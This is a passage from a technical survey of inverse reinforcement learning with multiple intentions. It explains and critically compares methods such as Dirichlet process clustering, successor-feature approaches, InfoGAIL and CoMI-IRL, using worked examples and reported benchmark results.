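With too few groups, EM has to merge different goals, and with too many it can split one goal into several. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) let the data influence the number of groups by using a Dirichlet process, a probability model that places no upper limit on that number.

The usual explanation of this model is the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant with an unlimited supply of tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a constant, α. Here the customers are trajectories and the tables are goals. If *nₖ* of the other *M* − 1 trajectories have goal *k*, then

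*P*(goal *k*) = *nₖ* / (*M* − 1 + α)

*P*(new goal) = α / (*M* − 1 + α)

Suppose nine trajectories have split into groups of six and three, and α is 1. Before anyone looks at its actions, the tenth trajectory has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one and a 10% chance of starting its own. Its actions then raise the probability of the goals that explain them well.

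Choi and Kim's algorithm repeatedly revisits each trajectory and uses these probabilities to propose a goal for it. If the goal is new, the algorithm draws a random reward function for it. It always accepts a proposal that explains the trajectory at least as well as the current goal, and has a 50% chance of accepting one that explains it half as well. It also adjusts each reward function slightly, with some randomness, to better fit the trajectories in its group. The algorithm produces a collection of plausible groupings instead of a single answer.

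They compared this method with EM on a simulated highway with three drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions but preferred different lanes, and the third drove slowly into other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories. The loss in the table is the value a driver would lose by following the best policy for the learned reward, averaged over ten datasets.

| Method | Loss | Groups found |
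|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | 0.52 | – |
| EM with up to 3 goals | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM with up to 6 goals | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when it was given the correct number of goals. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it must often have merged drivers with different goals. This was far worse than not grouping the trajectories at all. Choi and Kim blame local optima. Extra groups probably helped because they gave EM more chances to separate the drivers.

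In another test, four players of a *Mario Bros.* game supplied three trajectories each. One collected coins and killed enemies, another only collected coins, another only killed enemies, and the last did neither. The Dirichlet process method sorted the games into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games with those of the player who did both, and split the enemy killer's games into two groups. EM never found groups that matched the players, even after 100 restarts.

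A Dirichlet process still needs a value for α. With α = 1, it divides 100 demonstrations among about 5 goals on average and 1,000 among about 7.5, so a larger dataset raises the expected number of goals before any behaviour is considered. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) reports the best results with α between 0.5 and 1 in grid-world tests with three true goals. Higher values produced more goals and lower values fewer, and both made imitation worse. In a comparison where the true number of goals varied from one to six, versions of the method fixed at two or five goals did worse when they had the wrong number.

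*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) describes a method that favours a few large groups. Within each group, it uses the maximum-entropy approach that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes, which spreads probability over whole trajectories as evenly as the observed features allow. Across groups, it minimises the entropy of the groups' shares of the demonstrations. This entropy is 0.69 for two equal groups, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and zero for a single group.

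They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that removed blemished onions from a conveyor belt. On a visit to a processing shed, they had seen workers switch between picking up onions to inspect them and rolling them over to check many at once. The simulated expert used both techniques. The method found two groups in most runs, but only one in a few.

With the rolling technique, the expert removed 8 of 12 blemished onions and 4 good ones. The behaviour learned by the new method removed 6 blemished and 4 good onions, the Dirichlet process version 5 and 5, and EM 5 and 4. With careful inspection, the expert removed 4 blemished onions, and the three methods removed 3, 2 and 3 respectively. These differences are only one or two onions, so they are weak evidence about which method is better.

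The two groups of onion trajectories also have the same purpose, getting rid of bad onions. Their reward functions differ because the designers included a feature for checking several onions at once. A group found by these methods can therefore represent a technique, habit or style as easily as a conflicting aim.

Researchers can also fit models with different numbers of goals and compare them. When there were three true goals, Snoswell and colleagues found that the clustering error was lowest at *K* = 3 and that the reward error stopped improving there. But calculating either error requires knowing the true goals. For real data, they suggest testing predictions on held-out trajectories or using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for each extra parameter.

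In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) had to choose the number of goals for recordings of mice in a maze. They chose three, partly because the fit to held-out data levelled off from four goals onward. They also chose it because the maze had two obvious attractions, water and the way home, and because an earlier study had reported its main results for three goals.

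### Goals that change partway through

The mice posed another problem, because each one changed its goal during the recording. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' use of EM and Choi and Kim's method both assume that each trajectory has a single goal. Suppose a walker seeks the left for ten forks and turns left each time, then switches goals and turns right ten times. The two halves cancel out, leaving a posterior of 0.5 for each goal. If the model has a spare group, it can fit this walk about 11 times better by using that group for walkers with no preference, even though this walker had a preference at every fork.

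Sheng and colleagues instead calculate a posterior for every step. They replace the fixed share ρ*ₖ* in the E-step with a weight *fₖ* that can change along the trajectory:

*P*(goal *k* at step *i*) ∝ *fₖ*(steps so far) × π*ₖ*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

A small recurrent neural network computes the weights. It keeps a running summary of its past inputs, so the goal can depend on much earlier events, such as when a mouse last drank.

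They first checked the method on a simulated agent that became more likely to give up on its destination as it hit more barriers. The posterior switched sharply after repeated hits, although the data did not include the number of hits. Their main test used ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours and could get water at most once every 90 seconds. On held-out data, the model achieved a log-likelihood of −0.65 (closer to zero is better), compared with −0.73 for an earlier method that looked back over a fixed number of steps.

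The three goals looked like seeking water, going home and exploring. The first two had clear destinations that matched places in the maze. The exploring goal had no main destination and less decisive actions, so it may partly be a mix of behaviour that didn't fit the other two. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, the same method found four phases: approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. Apart from idling, these are successive steps in one task, so switching between them doesn't imply conflict.

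*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) studies students who used a computer tutor for probability and chose before each problem whether to solve it, study a worked example or share the work with the tutor. One method in the dissertation divides each student's record into stretches and groups the stretches, which allows for a student changing strategy during the course. It predicted decisions better than methods without this step, for the students and on three hospital datasets.

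### Features chosen by hand

Many of these methods describe rewards as weighted sums of features chosen in advance, and if a feature is missing, they can infer goals that nobody has. Suppose all the walkers at the forks want shade, which is on the left in the morning and on the right in the afternoon. If the log records only which way they turned, EM with two groups will sort them into left-seekers and right-seekers. In the Porto taxi data, most of the fitted rewards favoured the northern and western suburbs. Snoswell and colleagues suspect this reflects the large ring road there, in which case the drivers wanted a fast road and had no special liking for those suburbs.

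One remedy is to build better features automatically. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined simple features with logical "and", so that a reward could depend on "left side and morning" even if neither feature mattered on its own. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) instead divided the observations into small groups that each needed only a simple reward. Each reward is then easier to find, but a single complicated goal may look like several simple ones.

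Bighashdel and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The goals share the network's lower layers, which turn the recorded features into more useful ones, and each has its own small final layer. They tested it on grids where the reward depended on how many neighbouring squares had a certain colour, a rule that no weighted sum of the individual squares can express. Their method did much better there than EM or Choi and Kim's 2012 method, including when they applied the learned rewards to new grids.

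Islam's dissertation includes a version of EM that handles more than 140 continuous features, whereas an earlier study that applied EM to students used 17 discrete ones. It learned from only 53 students but predicted their choices better than two reinforcement learning policies trained on 2,716 and 1,819 records. It also did well when trained on one semester and tested on a later one. Islam included only students who had learned well, so the groups describe different ways of succeeding and leave out students who had other aims, such as finishing quickly.

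This version learns a policy for each group directly, so no one has to choose a reward formula. The policies can predict what a student will do next, but someone still has to work out what the students in each group wanted.

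## Separating shared features from individual goals

Sorting trajectories into groups works badly when actors differ by degree. A driver who balances speed against scenery in an unusual way may need a group of their own. Another approach describes every actor with the same features and lets only the weights differ. A trip by one driver can then help a model learn which roads are scenic, even if the next driver cares mostly about speed. Many sorting methods already used weighted features, but researchers usually had to choose the features, which newer methods learn.

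### Successor features

Suppose foragers on an island pick berries and mushrooms. Two features, written φ and also known as cumulants, count the berries and mushrooms picked at each step. An actor's preference vector *w* has one weight for each feature, and the actor's reward is

*r*(*s*, *a*) = φ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

Actor A likes berries and dislikes mushrooms, with weights (1, −1). Actor B has the opposite tastes, with weights (−1, 1).

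Successor features, written ψ, are the discounted totals of each feature that an actor can expect after taking an action and then following their usual policy:

ψ(*s*, *a*) = expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

The same weights apply at every step, so they also turn these totals into the value of the action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces successor features to a 2017 paper by Barreto and colleagues. These features generalize an older method that predicted future visits to every possible situation, which is impractical when there are very many.

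At one junction, the foragers can go east or west:

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| A's successor features (berries, mushrooms) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| B's successor features (berries, mushrooms) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Value to A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Value to B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A therefore prefers east and B prefers west. With noisy choice at a temperature of 1, A goes east 62% of the time and B goes west 60% of the time. The berries and mushrooms along each path are the same for both, but the two rows of successor features differ because A and B make different choices later.

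### Borrowing other actors' policies

Now a learner arrives that wants both foods but values berries more, with weights (1, 0.5). It can use a rule called generalised policy improvement (GPI), which scores each action using every known actor's successor features and the learner's own weights, then picks the highest score:

action = the *a* that maximizes max*ₖ* ψ*ₖ*(*s*, *a*) · *w*(learner)

Going east is worth 0.95 if the learner then behaves like A, and 0.35 if it behaves like B. Going west is worth 0.6 or 0.55, respectively. The learner goes east and repeats the calculation at the next junction, where it might follow B instead. If the successor features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good for the learner as copying any one actor throughout.

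This calculation does not use A's or B's preferences. The learner treats their successor features as forecasts of what their policies would collect, and values them with its own weights. A learner with weights (0.2, 1) would go west and follow B, for a value of 0.92. A learner with weights (−1, −1), which penalise both foods equally, could do no better than −0.6, even if there were a way to avoid both foods, because neither actor's policy avoids both.

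### Learning features from behaviour

Filos and colleagues learn both the features and the successor features from a log of behaviour, using an algorithm called inverse temporal difference learning (ITD). Each actor *k* has their own successor features ψ*ₖ* and preference vector *wₖ*, but all actors share one network that computes the features φ.

ITD alternates between two kinds of training. The first uses an imitation loss, which is small when the noisy-choice formula gives high probability to the actions that each actor took:

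imitation loss = −average of log [exp(ψ*ₖ*(*s*, *a*) · *wₖ*) / Σ exp(ψ*ₖ*(*s*, *b*) · *wₖ*)]

The direction of *wₖ* represents what the actor wants. The vector's length can also reflect how reliably the actor pursues it, since doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the temperature.

This loss alone does not yield a reward, because it fits only the long-run totals. The second kind of training uses a consistency loss to work out what happens at each step. An actor's expected totals should equal the features collected now plus the discounted totals from the next step onward:

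ψ*ₖ*(*s*, *a*) ≈ φ(*s*, *a*) + γψ*ₖ*(*s*′, *a*′)

The usual way to learn successor features uses this equation to find ψ from known values of φ, but ITD uses it to find φ from ψ. Suppose A's successor features are (0.9, 0.1) now and (1, 0.11) at the next step, and γ is 0.9. Discounting the next step's values gives (0.9, 0.099), which is almost the whole of the current total, so φ must be close to zero and A picked nothing on this step.

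The same φ has to satisfy this equation for every actor, so a berry bush has the same features regardless of which actor passes it. Multiplying φ by *wₖ* gives a reward function for each actor. This function is determined only up to scale and shaping, a kind of change to the reward that leaves the best policy the same. Filos and colleagues also penalize large weights, so the model tends to use only a few features to describe each actor.

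The learned features need not be ones a person would name. The total number of berries and mushrooms and the difference between them would describe the island equally well. A's weights would then be (0, 1) and B's would be (0, −1), which shows that neither actor cares about the total. A model with only the difference would explain both actors perfectly, but it could not represent the learner's wish for both foods.

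### Adding the learner's own rewards

Psi-Phi-learning, the full method of Filos and colleagues, adds data from the learner's own experience. The learner acts in the environment, and its designers set its goal by rewarding it. Training on a reward loss adjusts φ and the learner's weights *w* until φ · *w* predicts those rewards. On the island, these rewards could reveal the feature that A and B's behaviour does not.

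The method also trains successor features for the learner's own policy, and GPI considers this policy alongside those of the other actors. If the others do nothing useful, the learner can fall back on its own policy. The method keeps two estimates of each set of successor features and uses the more pessimistic one, to reduce the risk of overestimating an action's value.

### What the identity labels contribute

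The demonstrations have identity labels but no goal labels, and ITD uses the identity labels to select which successor features and preferences to update.

Filos and colleagues mark three baselines, but not ITD, as using "privileged task id information", a label for the task behind each demonstration. But if each actor has one lasting goal, the identity labels ITD receives group the trajectories by goal almost as well as task labels would. Task labels would only add information about which actors share a goal. The comparison with these baselines therefore doesn't show that ITD can sort demonstrations by itself.

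One preference vector per actor is not enough if the actor's goal changes. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) returns to expectation-maximization, with one preference vector for each group of trajectories, so it doesn't need identity labels. The researchers supply the features, so the method does not learn them.

### Tests on driving, coins and fruit

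To test the inferred rewards, Filos and colleagues trained a new agent on them and measured how well it did under the true rewards. A score of 1 means it did as well as the same kind of agent trained on the true rewards. Behaviour cloning and SQIL learn to imitate the demonstrators without inferring a reward, while GAIL infers one by training a network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrators'.

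| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITD | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Each score is an average of only three runs. ITD has a clear lead in the roundabout and a smaller one in CoinGrid, where agents collect coloured coins on a seven-by-seven grid. It shows no gain in FruitBot, where the agent sees only pixels and must collect fruit while avoiding obstacles. These scores measure how useful the rewards are for training, not how closely they match the true rewards.

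CoinGrid shows more directly what ITD learned. One feature responded mainly to red coins, another to green coins and two to yellow coins. Weighted sums of these features can therefore represent a preference for any mixture of colours.

Filos and colleagues tested the full method on a simulated highway, where the learner could watch the five nearest cars:

- When the other cars had the same goal as the learner, behaviour cloning and SQIL learned fastest, and Psi-Phi-learning was competitive.
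- When the other cars stood still and the learner had to speed up and reach a certain lane, imitation did badly. Psi-Phi-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.
- When the cars differed in their preferred speed, lane and following distance, Psi-Phi-learning did clearly better than every alternative.

The stationary cars, which the paper calls "adversarial", were useless as examples but were not programmed to mislead the learner. In all three cases the other drivers were scripted, so the results are weak evidence about human drivers.

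The full method also beat the alternatives in FruitBot, where one of the three demonstrators chose its actions at random. The inferred rewards were no better than imitation there, so something else must also have contributed to the advantage.

The learner's own experience also improved its predictions of other actors. In the roundabout, behaviour cloning predicted just over 80% of the other cars' actions in held-out data, and ITD alone did about as well. Psi-Phi-learning reached about 95% after the learner had practised several tasks of its own. A plausible reason is that the learner's rewards helped the model learn features that also mattered to the other drivers.

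### Transfer to new goals

A learner whose goal changes can keep the features and fit a new preference vector to the rewards it receives. In CoinGrid, Filos and colleagues tested this on tasks that rewarded one colour and penalized another, or penalized both. Before any practice on the new task, Psi-Phi-learning scored 0.2 on the tasks that mixed reward and penalty and −0.4 on the task that penalized both colours. After one episode, it scored the maximum of 1.0 on all the tasks. SQIL had not improved after one episode but also reached 1.0 after 100. These tasks suited the method because they only reweighted colours that the features already distinguished.

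Filos and colleagues also prove a limit on how much value the learner can lose by using GPI on a new goal instead of the best possible policy. The loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × [φ(max) × distance to the nearest actor's preferences + error terms]

where φ(max) is the largest size of the feature vector. The error terms grow with mistakes in the learned rewards and successor features. In words, the learner is safest when someone in the data wanted nearly what it wants now and the model has learned the features well. The proof assumes that each demonstrator acts optimally for their own goal, whereas ITD allows for noisy choices.

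The guarantee can be very loose. On the island, the learner's weights of (1, 0.5) are 1.5 units from A's. If φ(max) is 1, γ is 0.9 and the model makes no errors, the guarantee limits the learner's loss to 30 units. But with these numbers no policy could fall more than about 22 units short of the best one, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The formula is more useful for showing which demonstrators would help than for predicting how well the learner will do.

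### Learning the features in advance

Human demonstrations are harder to obtain than practice in a simulator. In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) therefore propose BASIS, a method that learns the features before it uses any demonstrations. It first trains an agent on several tasks with known rewards. The tasks share one set of features and successor features, but each has its own preference vector.

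When a new demonstrator appears, BASIS starts from the average of the preferences from the practice tasks. It keeps φ fixed and adjusts the weights and successor features using an imitation loss and a consistency loss. If the practice tasks covered the right features, BASIS mainly needs to find a short list of weights.

In one test, the agent practised picking red, orange and green fruit as three separate tasks. The demonstrator then wanted 80% red fruit and 20% orange, a mixture the agent had never practised. BASIS did better with less than a third of the demonstrations than the other methods did with all of them. Even with 10,000 demonstrations, its policy fell 15 points short of the demonstrator's score of 40. The results are averages over ten runs.

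BASIS also did best in the two driving simulators. In one highway test, its agent kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn, an imitation method with no practice phase. Without its own practice phase, BASIS still matched or beat the other methods in the fruit and highway tests, but it did poorly in the roundabout.

Abdulhai and colleagues expect the features to transfer because the practice tasks and the demonstrator's task come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to the demonstrator. An agent that had practised only picking fruit would have no reason to learn a feature for staying out of the rain.

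Behavioural foundation models learn features from exploratory data without any rewards. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) describes how such a model can then infer a task vector, which serves as the preference vector, from rewards, a stated goal or an expert's demonstrations. When rewards are available, the most common method is ordinary least squares, according to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026). For models based on successor features, *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the resulting policy is guaranteed to be optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features; the guarantee does not extend to other rewards.

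### Matching successor features without inferring a reward

Some recent work uses successor features to imitate an expert without estimating the expert's preference vector. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, train a learner until its expected feature totals match an expert's. At each stage, the gap between their totals acts as a temporary preference vector. If the expert collects (0.9, 0.1) and the learner collects (0.3, 0.3), the gap is (0.6, −0.2), so training pushes the learner to collect more berries and fewer mushrooms. The gap disappears once the totals match, so it is not an estimate of what the expert wants.

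The method can work from situations alone, without a record of the expert's actions. Across ten simulated movement tasks with one demonstration each, it scored 16% higher than its competitors on average. Nobody picked the features by hand. Features trained to help predict the next situation worked best, while features from a random, untrained network did well on four-legged robots but poorly on the other tasks.

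In these tests, the demonstrations for each task came from a single expert. With several experts, matching could repeat the mistake of pooling. If A always went east and B always went west, their average totals would be (0.5, 0.5), and a learner that matched those totals would collect equal amounts of both foods, which neither A nor B wants.

### Many actors with a few shared features

Filos and colleagues train separate successor features for every demonstrator, so the computation required grows in proportion to the number of demonstrators. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by applying the decomposition to policies. They describe each actor's policy as a weighted sum of a few shared functions of situation and action, and then convert those functions into rewards. The conversion takes a lot of computation, but it happens only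 once per shared function, however many actors there are. When they increased the number of actors from 8 to 128, the running time grew by a factor of about 1.8. The method needs a label showing which actor made each decision.

Sharing also helps the model estimate what an actor would want in places the actor never visited. The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards in those places, with 1 being a perfect correlation. Each actor supplied 10,000 decisions, and the results are averages over ten runs.

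| Method | Highway | FourRooms | RecSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Separate groups, using the best number of groups | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Shared functions with individual weights | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

FourRooms is a navigation game, and RecSim simulates people who choose recommended items and tire of a topic after too many clicks. In Highway and FourRooms, the best number of groups was one per actor, so grouping brought no benefit. Half the users in RecSim liked an even mixture of two topics. A weighted sum describes such users easily, but grouping them accurately may require a new group for each mixture.

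Tran and colleagues also changed the recommendations to show users less of their favourite topics, which put users in situations missing from their own data. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of time spent in such situations, two methods that fitted each user separately lost about 17 percentage points of the best possible return. The shared method showed no clear decline.

These tests favour the shared method in one respect, because the researchers gave every actor a reward that was a weighted sum of four hidden features. Tran and colleagues say they have yet to validate the method on real behaviour.

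Researchers use the same decomposition for people who rate a language model's answers. The model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns shared features of answers and a set of weights for each person. Raters only need to rank pairs of answers, without explaining their criteria. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared scoring functions, which it learns from prompts that several people have rated. Both methods require a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

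### When actors attend to different features

Actors can care about different things. If only one forager is bothered by bees, a model can include a feature for bees and give it a weight of zero for everyone else. Problems arise when the model lacks this feature or when the data contain too little evidence about it.

Suppose forager C likes berries (weight 1), is indifferent to mushrooms (weight 0) and strongly dislikes bees (weight −2). The eastern path offers 0.9 berries, 0.1 mushrooms and 0.8 bees, for a value of −0.7. The western path offers 0.5 berries, 0.2 mushrooms and no bees, for a value of 0.5, so C prefers west by 1.2 units. If a model has features only for berries and mushrooms, the smallest preference vector that reproduces this difference is about (−2.8, 0.7). The negative berry weight wrongly implies that C strongly dislikes berries, so the model would steer C away from a berry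 bush even if it had no bees.

Adding features reduces this risk. Filos and colleagues found that ITD did badly with too few features, but that extra features had little effect. Tran and colleagues found that performance declined gradually as they used fewer shared functions. But a model with at least as many features as actors can give each actor a private one, so it may fit everyone's behaviour without finding anything they share. In FruitBot, Filos and colleagues used 64 features for three demonstrators, so a good fit alone was not evidence that the demonstrators shared any.

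Even if a model has the right number of features, it can learn what is in a place only if the actors who visit differ in enough ways. A and B disagree about every berry and mushroom, but both care only about the difference between the amounts of the two foods. If only they visited a certain valley, a model could badly misestimate the total amount of food there and still predict their choices perfectly. The mistake would affect its predictions only when someone who wanted both foods arrived.

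Tran and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Their guarantee requires the actors who visit each situation to have weights that together cover every shared direction in which preferences can vary. To test this, they deleted data in selected situations from the actors who were most informative about one direction. Errors grew mainly in that direction, and by more than when they deleted the same amount of data without targeting those actors, so the variety of actors mattered as well as the amount of data. In another test, learning the shared functions from 128 actors instead of 8 raised the reward correlation for new actors by about 0.15.

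Places that nobody visits are even harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues simulated one actor who liked grass and another who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, their method correctly inferred that water was off limits to both. It also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden, because neither actor had any reason to go there.

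## Representing intentions as hidden variables

Most of the methods above represent an actor's goal with a reward function or a list of weights. Since 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks that use a hidden variable instead. They call it a code, an intention or an embedding, but they don't specify what it should represent. It may come to represent a goal, a driving style or anything else that helps the network meet its training objective.

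### Adversarial imitation with a hidden code

*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) and *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) present similar extensions of the imitation method GAIL, developed at about the same time.

At the start of each practice run, the algorithm draws a code at random, such as 1 or 2, and gives it to the policy along with the current situation. A discriminator network then estimates whether each action came from the policy or from the data, and another network tries to guess the code from the policy's behaviour. In Hausman and colleagues' version, the policy earns this reward at each step:

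log *D*(*s*, *a*) + λ log *Q*(*c* | *s*, *a*)

Here *D* is the discriminator's probability that the step came from a demonstrator, *Q* is the other network's probability for the code that the policy actually received, and λ sets the balance between the two. (A further term keeps the policy's actions varied.) The policy therefore does best when its behaviour resembles the demonstrators' and also makes the code easy to infer.

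Without the second term, the policy can ignore the code and imitate whatever is easiest. Hausman and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-jointed arm whose demonstrators reached for one of two targets. They removed all labels and shuffled the steps, so the algorithm had no information about which steps belonged together. Plain GAIL learned to reach only one target. With the second term, each code led to a different target. In another test, the demonstrators were two-legged robots that ran forwards, ran backwards or jumped. Plain GAIL learned only to jump, while the new method learned all three behaviours.

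When there were four targets and the code had four possible values, the arm learned to reach every target. Letting the code be any number in a range avoids fixing the number of goals in advance, but the arm then learned to reach only two of the four.

### What the code can stand for

Li and colleagues describe the extra term as an approximation to mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a code *c* and a trajectory τ,

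*I*(*c*; τ) ≥ expected value of log *Q*(*c* | τ) + *H*(*c*)

*H*(*c*) is the entropy of the code, which is 0.69 when there are two equally likely values. The right-hand side is then 0.69 if the network always identifies the code with certainty and zero if it gives both values equal probability, whether or not the code corresponds to a goal.

Suppose half the walkers at the forks want to go left and half want to go right, and half of each group walk quickly and half slowly. A code with two values could represent either direction or speed. In both cases, the policy's steps can match the data overall and reveal the code completely, so both solutions score 0.69 and the objective does not favour direction over speed.

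Even a code for direction would misdescribe the walkers. The policy would score best by always going left with one code and always right with the other, but real left-seekers turn right at 27% of forks. The discriminator would not detect this, because it evaluates one step at a time and the total numbers of left and right turns would be correct.

Li and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained plain GAIL on data from people overtaking another car on the left or the right in a racing simulator. The learner's car passed on the right and then swerved suddenly to the left. They attribute this to the discriminator, which evaluated individual moments rather than whole manoeuvres.

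With a two-valued code, Li and colleagues' own method learned to pass on either side as instructed. From single moments of human driving, it identified the side correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. On bends, the code selected the inside or the outside lane. These codes describe manoeuvres rather than goals, since drivers want to get ahead whether they pass on the left or the right. This suited Li and colleagues' aim of finding any hidden cause of variation, including skills and habits.

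Hausman and colleagues call their code a "latent intention", but one of their tests shows that it need not represent a goal. They gave the arm a single target and a code with two values, and the arm reached the target by a different route for each value. The second route came from the training reward, which favours behaviour that reveals the code, and not from differences between the demonstrators, who had all reached the target in one consistent way. Hausman and colleagues had thinned out the demonstrations to allow this variation.

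Codes in these methods can't record where an actor started, because the algorithm draws them independently of the starting position. A code can still select a position that the policy moves the actor to soon afterwards, such as a lane. In methods that calculate the hidden variable from recorded behaviour, the variable can record the starting position.

In some later work, the code explicitly stands for a style. Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, gave the policy a short stretch of driving to continue and judged the method by how well its codes matched driving-style labels it had not seen.

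### Adding a few labels

In *Triple-GAIL*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2020) object that methods without labels separate behaviours "without considering semantic information or task context". They instead trained a model on recordings of highway traffic, labelled by rule as changing lanes to the left, staying in lane or changing lanes to the right. They describe these labels as intentions. But one driver may move left to overtake and another to let someone join the road, so even a model that predicts the labels perfectly has not learned the reason for the manoeuvre.

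Because labelling all the data is expensive, *Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues) labels only 0.5–2% of it and splits the hidden variable in two. One part is a skill code that must match the labels, and the other can represent variations in style within a skill. This makes the skill code less likely to represent differences in style instead, although the people who write the labels still decide what counts as a skill.

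Fu and colleagues also let the algorithm learn how common each skill is. Suppose that 90% of the data shows walking and 10% shows jumping, but the algorithm draws two codes equally often. To match the data, the policy could walk all the time with one code, but would then have to walk 80% of the time with the other, so neither code would mean jumping. If the algorithm can learn to draw the codes in a 90–10 ratio, each can stand for one skill.

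### Grouping behaviour before learning rewards

CoMI-IRL, a method from Mone and colleagues, first groups trajectories by how similar they look and only then fits a reward to each group. Expectation-maximization combines these two tasks, using guessed rewards to form the groups.

The first stage trains a transformer to turn each trajectory into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes it. The transformer processes each trajectory twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, which produces two slightly different vectors. Training pulls these two together and pushes them away from the vectors of other trajectories. It also pulls the vector for a short segment of a trajectory towards the vector for the whole trajectory.

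This favours features that stay the same throughout a trajectory, which include an actor's destination but also a limp or a habit of driving fast.

The algorithm then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the links form separate networks, each network becomes a group. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for clusters with many links inside them and few between them, so users don't have to specify the number of groups. Finally, a standard single-goal method learns a reward for each group.

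Mone and colleagues compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL on five simulated robots. They trained an expert for each behaviour and recorded 100 demonstrations from each. Ess-InfoGAIL had to assume 3, 6 or 12 behaviours. The table shows how well the groups matched the experts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the groups give no information about which expert produced a trajectory. The number of experts is in brackets.

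| Method | Reacher (6) | Pusher (6) | Walker (3) | Hopper (3) | HalfCheetah (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 assumed | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, 6 assumed | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 assumed | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| CoMI-IRL | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best with the correct number of behaviours, but even then it only matched CoMI-IRL on Hopper and did worse on the other four robots. The results for the wrong numbers are harder to interpret. Mone and colleagues simulated too few behaviours by removing the labelled examples of some of them, and too many by duplicating labelled examples. The duplicates presumably gave the same behaviour several labels, which would confuse any method that relied on the labels.

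The advantage of the learned vectors also depended on the robot. On Pusher and Hopper, a standard clustering algorithm grouped the raw trajectories by expert perfectly, given the number of experts. The learned vectors mattered more on Reacher and Walker, where that algorithm scored only 0.43 and 0.53.

### Different behaviour with the same goal

Reacher is a two-jointed arm with six possible targets, but CoMI-IRL found 12 groups. Mone and colleagues discovered that it had split the demonstrations for each target by which way the elbow was bent. The score of 0.84 is what a perfect six-way grouping would get if every group were cut in half.

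They regard this as an advantage because a user can then choose how the arm bends. But it also means that a group represents a target and a posture together. The posture may not even be a choice, because in the version of this test that Fu and colleagues designed, the joints start at random angles, so the elbow's bend may partly depend on how the arm started.

The split also affected the rewards. Mone and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (opposite), where unrelated rewards score about 0.71. The better version of CoMI-IRL averaged 0.71 for the separate Reacher groups, while Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.62 with six behaviours. The true reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to the target, but each learned reward also penalized the other elbow position.

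When Mone and colleagues merged the two rewards for each target by taking the higher one in each situation, the distance fell to 0.54. Someone who did this with real data would first have to work out which groups shared a goal. On the other four robots, CoMI-IRL's rewards were closer to the truth, with distances of 0.34 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the best versions of Ess-InfoGAIL.

### The same behaviour with different goals

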